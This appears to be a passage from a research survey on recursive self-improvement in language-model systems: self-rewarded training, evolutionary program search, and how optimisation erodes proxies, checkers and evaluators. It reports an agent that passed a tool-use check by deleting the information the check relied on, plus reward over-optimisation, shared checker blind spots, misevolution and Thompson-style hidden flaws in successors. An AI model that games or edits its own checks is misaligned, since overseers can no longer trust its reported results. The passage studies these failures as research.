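Majority voting can mislead a model even if the model doesn't give the same answer to everything. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that rewards tied to a model's confidence are most wrong when the model is confidently mistaken. Suppose that out of 16 attempts, ten give the same wrong answer, four give the right one and two give other wrong answers. Majority voting rewards the ten and withholds reward from the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If the majority answer had been right, all 16 rewards would have been correct. In general, when the majority answer is wrong, the share of wrong rewards is $p_m + p_t$, where $p_m$ is the share of attempts that give the majority answer and $p_t$ is the share that give the right answer.

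Training on these rewards creates a self-confirming loop. The wrong answer becomes more common, which increases the model's confidence in it and makes it more likely to win the next vote. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems, Tan and colleagues added errors to correct rewards and found that rewarding wrong answers, which teaches the model to repeat them, did more damage than failing to reward right ones, which slows learning.

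They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO problems with different sources of reward. The table shows averages over six maths tests. The middle column gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct, and the last column gives the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Source of reward | Single attempts correct | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
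| None (original model) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |
| The model's verdict on its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Match with the majority answer | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Share of votes for each answer | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Two models' combined judgement | 37.5 | 52.8 |

Only the training in the second row used an outside signal of which answers were right. Asking the model for a verdict on its own answers roughly halved its accuracy. Rewarding each answer by its share of the votes worked less well than using a simple majority, even though it should have softened the effect of confident mistakes and would reduce the average error in the rewards in the example above.

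The best method that didn't use correct answers trained two models. Each trained on different questions, but both answered every question, and the reward depended on their combined votes. When they disagreed, the method gave less weight to the leading answer. This weakened the link between a model's confidence and its reward, though it can't remove mistakes that both models make. After training, Tan and colleagues merged the two models into one.

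### Why wrong votes can still teach something

When a model learns from votes among its own answers, it may improve even on a question where its most common answer is wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang argue that the effect of a vote depends on the other questions in the same batch. A training step adds up the changes suggested by hundreds of questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question.

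What matters is therefore whether the mistakes on different questions push in the same direction. If $B$ changes have a typical size $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$, their total has size

$$s\sqrt{B\,(1 + (B-1)\rho)}.$$

If 256 changes are unrelated, $\rho = 0$ and they mostly cancel, so the total is $16s$. At the start of training, the changes suggested by correct answers had an alignment of about 0.022 on questions where the majority was right. With that alignment, 256 changes add up to about $41s$. The errors that the votes introduced had an alignment of at most about 0.0004, no more than random rewards would produce.

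Across five models from two families, the expected change from learning from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the change from learning from correct answers, within measurement error. In the first batch for one model, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined change still made the right answer more likely on 82 percent of them.

They then deliberately reversed some correct rewards. They compared directions using a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Reversing about 20 percent of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length lowered it to 0.29, and reversing about 31 percent by that rule lowered it to −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way. An error shared across questions can therefore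 do much more harm than many unrelated ones.

This also helps explain the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. If a model gives the same final answer to every question, its error is the same everywhere, so nothing cancels it. Wilson and colleagues' main training runs were probably too short to show the collapse. They report results up to step 20, or about 5,000 questions, whereas the DAPO run peaked after at least 6,400. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but the answers from Wilson and colleagues' model had already started to become much more random after step 15.

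Even in these short runs, training on votes worked less well than training on correct answers. On a test of 500 maths problems, the original model's majority answer was right 74.7 percent of the time. Training on votes raised this to 77.2 percent, and training on correct answers raised it to 84.5 percent. The gains in single-attempt accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give its majority answer more often.

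The two papers also differ on fixed votes, which are taken from the original model. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes kept training stable and worked about as well as fresh ones. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the change that correct answers would. Both could be right, because the first result concerns accuracy over a whole run and the second concerns the direction of individual steps. The model may learn less from fixed votes at each step but be able to continue training for longer.

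### When the model also writes the questions

In the experiments so far, people supplied the questions. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes these too. It makes two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. As Chen and colleagues describe, the Challenger learns to write problems at the limit of what the Solver can do, and the two improve together. The system generates both the problems and the majority votes that stand in for correct answers, so only the starting model and the rules of the procedure come from outside.

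Absolute Zero, from the same year, also has a model write its own problems, in this case about programming, but checks the solutions by running code. If a problem is to predict what a program prints when given the number 7, running the program gives the correct answer. The model trains on "zero data" but still receives an outside test result for every solution.

This difference matters more as the problems get harder. The Solver's attempts give different answers to problems at the limit of its ability, and the majority answer to such problems is more likely to be wrong. R-Zero's Challenger therefore tends to produce the questions on which the system's own labels are least reliable. A code executor is as accurate on hard problems as on easy ones if the program runs and finishes.

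Models that write their own questions also tend to write the same kinds of question. Chen and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which question writers settled on a narrow band of problems that earned reward but gave the solver little new to learn. For example, if multiplying two four-digit numbers always counts as medium difficulty, a Challenger rewarded for medium difficulty could produce thousands of these problems and none about geometry.

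A code executor does not prevent this narrowing, since it can confirm answers to similar problems as easily as to varied ones. Chen and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to train several groups of models that set and evaluate problems for one another. This makes it harder for a model to keep setting itself the same kinds of problems, but all the models could still converge on similar ones.

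### Faults to fix or a limit on what models can learn

Some researchers see collapse as an engineering problem. Chen and colleagues cite one study of self-play that attributes avoiding collapse to two things developers can control: which examples enter the training data and what ties the reward to reality. Another study traces failures in training on reasoning to unbalanced data and excessively long reasoning, both of which the researchers could fix. With the two-model method of Tan and colleagues, performance kept improving as they increased the training set from 8,000 to 1,024,000 examples, none of which came with correct answers. This is good evidence that self-rewarded training doesn't have to collapse quickly.

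Tan and colleagues' table supports the more pessimistic view that the gains only bring out what the original model could already do. Every self-rewarded model, including two types not shown in the table, solved fewer problems than the original when given eight attempts at each. Most became more reliable on single attempts but lost some of the variety that let the original eventually find an answer. But training on correct answers raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by only 0.7 percentage points, so much of the limit may come from this kind of training rather than from self-judgement.

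These gains are harder to interpret because most of the experiments described here used Qwen models. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Almost any training that made the models use skills they already had might therefore have produced some of the improvement.

Wilson and colleagues show that learning can spread between problems. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult problems that were not in the training set. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the samples would explain. Training therefore did more than sharpen each answer separately. But this doesn't show that the model learned to solve anything new, because the right answers could already have been among the original model's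 64 attempts at each problem. A stronger test would use problems that the original model fails to solve in thousands of attempts.

Training that only makes existing abilities more reliable can still produce a large practical gain. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 50-step task about 0.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. An AI system that did research would need this kind of reliability, so a model could become much better at improving AI systems without learning any step it couldn't already do.

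But majority-vote training has its own limit, because it learns from disagreement. In the usual method, each answer's reward depends on how it compares with the average for its question. Once all the attempts at a question agree, the model learns nothing more from it, whether they are right or wrong. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a single competition, it quickly settled on its answers and stopped improving, although its accuracy remained high. New questions can restore disagreement, but if the model does this by making them harder, its majority answers become less reliable.

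## Self-improving programs scored by an outside test

An outside test can be informative even when all of a model's attempts agree, since a hundred identical programs can all fail it. Several recent systems use such tests to improve programs. Some of those programs help train AI models, and in a few systems the program changes its own code.

### How evolutionary program search works

These systems all use a method called evolutionary program search. They keep an archive of programs and their scores, and add to it by repeating four steps.

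1. The system picks a program from the archive, usually favouring those with high scores.
2. A language model reads the program and proposes a change to it.
3. The system runs the changed program, and an automatic test scores the result.
4. If the new program qualifies, the system adds it to the archive.

Outside information enters in the third step. The language model may predict that a change will make the program faster, but only running the program shows whether it does. The method resembles Ashby's proposal for a chess machine, but a language model proposes much better changes than random ones, so the search needs far fewer attempts.

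FunSearch, an early system of this kind, evolved one function of up to 20 lines. It used millions of samples from a small language model, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can evolve hundreds of lines of code, needs only thousands of samples, and can use about 100 hours of computing time to test one candidate. AlphaEvolve also benefits from larger language models, which FunSearch did not. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a system that helps build better language models must also be able to benefit from them.

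AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. When Novikov's team removed the archive, so that the language model always started from the same program, the results got worse on both problems they tried. The method doesn't seem to depend on Google's software, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

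### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

AlphaEvolve also worked on the computer systems that train and run Google's AI models.

| What it changed | Result | How people made sure it still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average | The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini, Google's language model | Code runs 23 percent faster, and training takes 1 percent less time | It could change how to divide up the work but not the calculation itself |
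| Code for running a language model's attention step | 32 percent faster | They compared its output with the original's on random inputs, then experts checked it |
| Circuit in an AI chip | Fewer unnecessary bits, a saving that other design tools also found | Chip designers verified the new circuit |

The last column matters because a test of speed alone would accept code that gives wrong answers quickly, like the sorting program that returned its list unsorted. For the first two changes, people prevented this by limiting what AlphaEvolve could alter. Every way of dividing up a matrix multiplication gives the same product, so AlphaEvolve could search for the fastest.

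The faster training code is the clearest published case of such a system's output feeding back into AI development. Gemini models write the changes that AlphaEvolve tests, and one of those changes now speeds up Gemini's training. Future versions of AlphaEvolve can use the resulting models.

So far, this feedback is weak. If making the code 23 percent faster saves 1 percent of total training time, the code took up only about 5 percent of that time, and speeding it up can't save more than that. Larger savings would have to come from other parts of the system. Faster training also doesn't make a model better unless the developers use the savings well. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each round of feedback takes months.

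The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov's team say that optimising this code used to take several months of dedicated work and now takes days of automated experiments, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier figure as weeks. The company's update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a task that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't show whether AlphaEvolve now finds comparable improvements with less computation than before, as Sunehag's definition of recursive improvement requires.

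### An agent that edits its own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves whatever code its users give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves its own code. It takes the idea of a self-rewriting program from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but evaluates changes by test results instead of proofs.

The archive starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and working methods, but not the language model. In each round, the system picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. It uses the agent's test results to suggest a new feature, which the agent adds to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

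After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. The original agent had solved 20 percent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Some of the changes were simple, such as viewing and editing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another change was to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt.

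Zhang and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the system.

- When the original agent made all the changes, so that improved agents could not use their new abilities to improve others, progress soon levelled off.
- When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, it made very little progress on SWE-bench Verified, since one bad change made later improvements harder.
- When the system kept the archive but always modified the highest-scoring agent, it reached 39.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified instead of 50 percent.

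Progress levelled off without self-modification, which is the best evidence that the improvement was recursive. Agents that got better at coding apparently also got better at changing agents, which is itself a coding task. The archive helped because good changes sometimes came after bad ones. The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored lower than their parents, which a system that kept only improvements would have discarded.

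The changes would be less useful if they worked with only one language model. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, against 19 percent for the original agent. The agent from the Polyglot run, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini, barely beat the original when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 36.8 percent of Polyglot tasks against 35.6 percent. Zhang's team treat both results as signs of general improvement, but a gain of about one percentage point suggests that the Polyglot run mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and Claude did not.

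In a separate case study, the system's task was to stop agents from falsely claiming they had used tools. One agent got a high score without solving the problem by removing the information the check relied on. Like Eurisko, the program could change something its own evaluation depended on.

### How far to trust the benchmark scores

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because it no longer considered the benchmark a good measure of coding ability. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes the company's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

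The 138 problems make up 27.6 percent of the benchmark, so at least 16 percent of all its problems have faulty tests. Faulty tests and memorized solutions probably don't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. Tests that reject correct solutions would tend to lower the scores of both the original agent and the improved one, and both agents ran on the same language model, so both could draw on whatever solutions it had memorized in training. The improved agent may have been better at getting the model to use those solutions, though, so the true gain could be smaller than 30 percentage points.

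Faulty tests would do more harm to a stronger system. Once a program has solved nearly all the problems that have sound tests, it can raise its score only by finding whatever answers the faulty tests accept. A self-improving program could then keep getting higher scores without getting better at coding.

Picking the best agent can also inflate its score, because an agent may rank first partly by luck. The score rose 24 points, from 14 to 38 percent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. The SWE-bench result may be too high for the same reason, since it comes from tasks that also guided the search. But the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent, even though Polyglot had played no part in its development, so much of the improvement was real.

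### Systems that edit their improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into suggestions, and the program could not change it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one system without this restriction, Gödel Agent, a slightly earlier program that modifies its own code while it runs. The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to modify by judging whole lines of descent instead of single agents.

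In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend the Darwin Gödel Machine with a program that can rewrite both of its parts, the one that does the task and the one that makes changes. It improved about as much as the earlier system on coding, but had more of an advantage on other tasks, where getting better at the task doesn't necessarily make a program better at editing code.

One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The program's score rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a reviewer that people had designed. The starting score is misleading, because the first version failed to give its answers in the required format, and flipping a coin would get about half right. When the part that makes changes could not change itself, the typical score stayed at zero. The original Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59 percent after people adapted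 its instructions to the task, which was not statistically significantly different from 71 percent.

The researchers then tested whether the program had learned anything general about making improvements. They gave a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, to versions that had developed on paper review and robot control. Each version had 50 attempts to produce a better grader, and the part that made changes stayed fixed during the test. The original version typically produced no improvement, while the developed versions improved the grader substantially. They had already acquired useful features such as a lasting memory and a way to track performance.

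This comes close to Sunehag's test for recursive improvement, because the evaluator and the number of attempts stayed the same. But some attempts can use more computation than others, so the developed versions may have used more in total. Part of the gain may also have come from fixing the original grader's output format, which had caused it to score zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

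In the main Hyperagents experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing which version to modify all stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" for systems with no fixed external anchor, so by their definition these experiments show bounded self-improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), however, describes both Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as "fully open-ended".

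### Training a language model without supervision

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents change the code around a language model but not the model itself. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does change the model. The system ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention, to prepare it for a public contest of logic puzzles. It started from working training code that people had supplied.

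Each round used eight copies of an AI agent, all starting from the original training code. One copy repeated the standard training to measure random variation, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training method. Other agents then summarised the results and wrote a search plan for the next round. In an earlier design, specialised agents had built on one another's unfinished work. That design failed because unnoticed differences accumulated and made the results impossible to compare.

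| Round | Internal score | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Original training code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score mainly by working on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness. Accuracy on these puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the contest score barely moved. When the agents gave equations less weight in training, accuracy on them fell but the contest score did not. In the fourth round, the system therefore looked for changes that might improve the contest score even if they lowered the internal one.

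Shi's team present this as evidence that an autonomous system can change what it counts as evidence, not just search for higher scores. But people had given the system fixed instructions to treat the contest score as authoritative and any gap between the two scores as a warning. The system worked out where the gap came from and how to respond, but did not have to discover that the internal score might be wrong.

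The system probably could not have noticed the problem without the contest score. Judged by the internal score alone, the third round was a breakthrough and the fourth was a step backwards. The sudden jump in accuracy on equations might have seemed suspicious, and the system could have written new puzzles to check it. That would have helped if the model had learned peculiarities of particular puzzles in the internal test, but not if the contest contained a different mixture of puzzles. The system could learn about that mixture only from the contest score, which showed that equations were not what was holding the model back there. A few outside scores were apparently enough to redirect the search.

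The evidence comes from a single run on one benchmark. The final improvement in the contest score, from 0.85 to 0.86, is small enough to be due to chance. The contest score also guided the search, so it was no longer a fully independent test of the final model.

The starting code probably also mattered a great deal. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports on AI agents that post-trained four small models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the resulting models solved between 0 and 3 percent of the problems on average, while versions given ordinary post-training solved 29 percent. The models and tasks differ from those in the Amazon experiment, but the results suggest that agents can be good at improving a working training method without being able to create one.

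### What people still have to supply

These systems made substantial improvements where a program could score the results, but people chose the objective and decided what the systems could change. With AlphaEvolve, the user typically provides the test, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments in a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts could be right, since a test is much quicker to write when the user already knows exactly what to measure.

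Programs have started to take over some of the other choices. AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, and it did worse at finding matrix multiplication methods without this feature. In preliminary experiments, Hyperagents also let its program change the rule for choosing which version to modify next. Neither change gives the program control over the test that scores it.

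Some goals are hard to test automatically. AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to score qualities such as a program's simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues have not optimised it for this, and such scores can have the same biases as those from other learned judges. The researchers also exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, which rules out much of natural science.

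## How growing optimisation weakens the checks on it

A test that people supply can be accurate at first but become a less reliable guide as a system gets better at scoring well on it. The system may find the test's errors, or the system and the test may have some of the same errors. The system may also influence the test, for example by producing the data used to train it or by running the software that reports the result.

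### When a system optimises a score too far

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises that prediction too far. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead of people to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models on the results. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and used the large model to measure the answers' true quality.

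True quality rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by a distance $d$. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. They tried two methods, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers and reinforcement learning. The gains in true quality followed the formulas

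$$R_{\text{pick}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ (figures for illustration), the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000.

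Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same spread. A high score is then partly luck, but each extra point still brings half a point of quality on average.

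*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 percent | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49 percent | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2 percent | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, but the rare answer C has a superficial feature that raises its score. If the model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the averages are as follows.

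| Answers written | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four attempts, the proxy mostly helps the model avoid B. With a hundred, C turns up at least once in 87 percent of cases, and the proxy selects it whenever it appears. The proxy hasn't changed, and a check on typical answers would still show that it is useful.

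An imperfect proxy does not always cause the true score to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The effect depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common. Moser and colleagues proved that the true score can also drift downward even when every measurement is exact.

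### Recent measurements

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall when a language model judged answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Developers use this method for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Every 20 training steps, the researchers had a stronger model from another company grade answers to separate test questions. Using the stronger model throughout would have cost about 20 times as much.

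In a medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores from both judges rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The stronger judge could also be wrong, but strictness alone would lower its scores throughout, not make them fall while the other judge's rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning fails if the judge's errors change along with the answers. They also found that the answers had become less varied and more like templates, which supports their interpretation.

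The evidence in *Better Call Reward* (2026) doesn't depend on a second judge, because the correct answers were known. Training a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward changed 141 of 320 test answers from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a reader who judged them by how lawyerly they sounded would have thought the model had improved.

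Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a model directly on preferences, and the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted those results well.

Gao and colleagues did not find that more capable models exploit a proxy sooner. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same distance, and the gap between their proxy and true scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only two sizes. They also warned that their formulas might fail for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively, which the models they tested were not.

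### How much outside judgement optimisation needs

One remedy is to collect new human judgements as the model changes and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances covered with each proxy add up. If $k$ proxies each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

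Using $k$ new proxies adds $\beta d \log k$. Ten add about $2.3\beta d$, and a hundred add twice that. They reduce the damage from answers unlike the old training data but not the loss from random noise, which is part of $\alpha$. The estimate comes from a calculation rather than an experiment.

Two other remedies made a fixed proxy harder to exploit but left most of the problem unsolved. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. In the science run, the stronger judge's score then fell by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) reports that a second method narrowed the gap between a training score and an independent judge's score by about a fifth.

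Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true improvement a given number of outside judgements can support. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant to any one question. The system has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and its KL divergence from the original model can't exceed $K$. They prove that its average gain in true quality is at most

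$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Optimising harder raises $K$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it very slowly. If every answer is relevant, so that $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37 percent. Doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality grew about as slowly as the theorem predicts. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest proxy the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 percent of the variation and the plain logarithm 99.0 percent. As in the 2022 experiments, a large reward model took the place of people.

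If this result carries over to real systems, a self-improving system that searched harder in every round but kept the same set of human judgements would eventually stop benefiting from the extra search, and might get worse because of it. But the theorem covers only systems that learn about quality through comparisons chosen in advance. The limit doesn't apply to a theorem-proving program, which can check each new proof as it finds it. A system that chose its comparisons based on earlier results might also need fewer of them, as Zenil's loops did when they chose their own questions.

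### When the checker has the same blind spots

A checker can also fail without optimisation pressure if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose 10 percent of the changes a system proposes are faulty, and its checker misses 10 percent of faults. If the errors are independent, 1 percent of all proposals will be faulty and still get through.

Now suppose that half the faults come from a misconception that the checker shares, so it misses all of them, and that it still misses 10 percent of the rest. The shared faults account for 5 percent of proposals and the missed ordinary faults for another 0.5 percent, so 5.5 percent of proposals are faulty and pass the check. About nine in ten of these contain a shared fault. A developer who had tested the checker only on ordinary faults would still believe that it missed only 10 percent of faults.

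The problem gets worse if the system learns from the changes that pass. In the table below, each round's proposals contain the same mix of faults as the changes accepted in the previous round, and the checker never rejects a sound change.

| Round | Proposals with ordinary faults | Proposals with shared faults | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 percent | 5.0 percent | 4.5 percent |
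| 2 | 0.52 percent | 5.2 percent | 0.47 percent |
| 3 | 0.05 percent | 5.3 percent | 0.05 percent |

After selection, nearly all of the system's remaining faults are ones the checker can't detect. The checker rejects so few proposals that the system seems to have almost stopped making mistakes, but more than 5 percent of its proposals are still faulty.

A model judging itself is the extreme case, but different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would agree a third of the time if they chose their wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Part of this may come from the questions, since some wrong answers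 are nearly right and likely to mislead any capable model. Whatever the cause, a developer who picks the most accurate checker available may get a less independent one.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues developed a measure of how similarly two models behave and found that language models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. If a self-improving system used such a judge to choose its successors, the successors might come to resemble the judge, which would make the judge less likely to notice their mistakes.

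Hiding the improver's work from the checker is only a limited safeguard. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, which improves a model's training data, its parameters and the software around it. One copy of the model writes a question and an answer, and a second copy has to reach the same answer without seeing it, so it can't simply endorse the first copy's answer. But both copies have the same parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that the procedure doesn't correct errors they share.

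The remedy is to add a second checker that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it makes more of them. In the example above, 5.5 percent of proposals were faulty changes that passed the check. Adding a checker with the same blind spots as the first lowers this to 5.05 percent. Adding one that misses half of all faults, but whose errors are unrelated to the first checker's, lowers it to 2.75 percent.

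### When the evaluator learns from the system

Developers could try to make a test harder to exploit by improving it along with the system. A fixed rubric gives a model a stable target, and Chen and colleagues expect any fixed benchmark to eventually stop being a good measure. An evaluator that sees the system's latest answers can learn to recognise new ways of exploiting the test. Chen and colleagues describe research agents that develop their own rubrics, and a method called Self-Trained Verification that focuses mainly on improving the evaluator. If a better evaluator leads to better training data, and the resulting model makes an even better evaluator, the two could keep improving each other.

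But an evaluator that learns from a system's output can also learn to accept the system's mistakes. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether training a verifier on its own judgements removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere. The Red Queen Gödel Machine doesn't answer that question, because human grades constrained its grader.

A system can also change the feedback it receives without anyone training a new evaluator. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that takes an agent in a harmful direction. The paper reports that an agent's safety training could weaken as it accumulated memories of past tasks, and that tools it wrote and reused could introduce security flaws. In one illustration, a customer-service agent learns from past interactions to give refunds too readily. The customers' ratings may be sincere, but they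 measure whether customers are pleased, not whether the refunds were justified.

MetaRSI-v1 has a stricter rule, "improve the working signal, never the anchor". The working signal is the feedback the system uses from day to day, such as its diagnosis of why it failed a task. The anchor is a sealed evaluator and its test questions. No part of the system can change the anchor, the rule for releasing a new version or the record of resources spent. The reasoning is that a system able to edit its own test could raise its score just by making the test easier.

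Under this rule, a 35-billion-parameter model gained an average of 10.9 points on four coding and reasoning benchmarks. This shows that a system can improve with a sealed anchor, but Tan and Sun's team did not compare it with an anchor that the system could change. They say that gains made with a changeable anchor would refute their claim if they also showed up on a sealed one. Such a result seems quite possible, because a system free to lower its standards may still sometimes improve. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that nobody should believe such gains until someone checks them elsewhere.

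Even a sealed anchor gives the system a clue with every verdict, as any gate does, and it can become outdated. Someone outside the improvement process therefore has to replace it from time to time.

### When a system controls the check

An evaluator can have the right standards and still fail if it doesn't inspect the program that runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how this could happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine instructions. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so programmers use the old version of the compiler to build the new one.

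Thompson described a compiler that added a hidden flaw to another program and also added this behaviour to every new version of itself. Programmers could read every line of the new compiler's source code and find nothing wrong, because the old compiler added the hidden behaviour when it built the new one. The same could happen with any system that builds its own successor, if the people checking the successor look only at its design.

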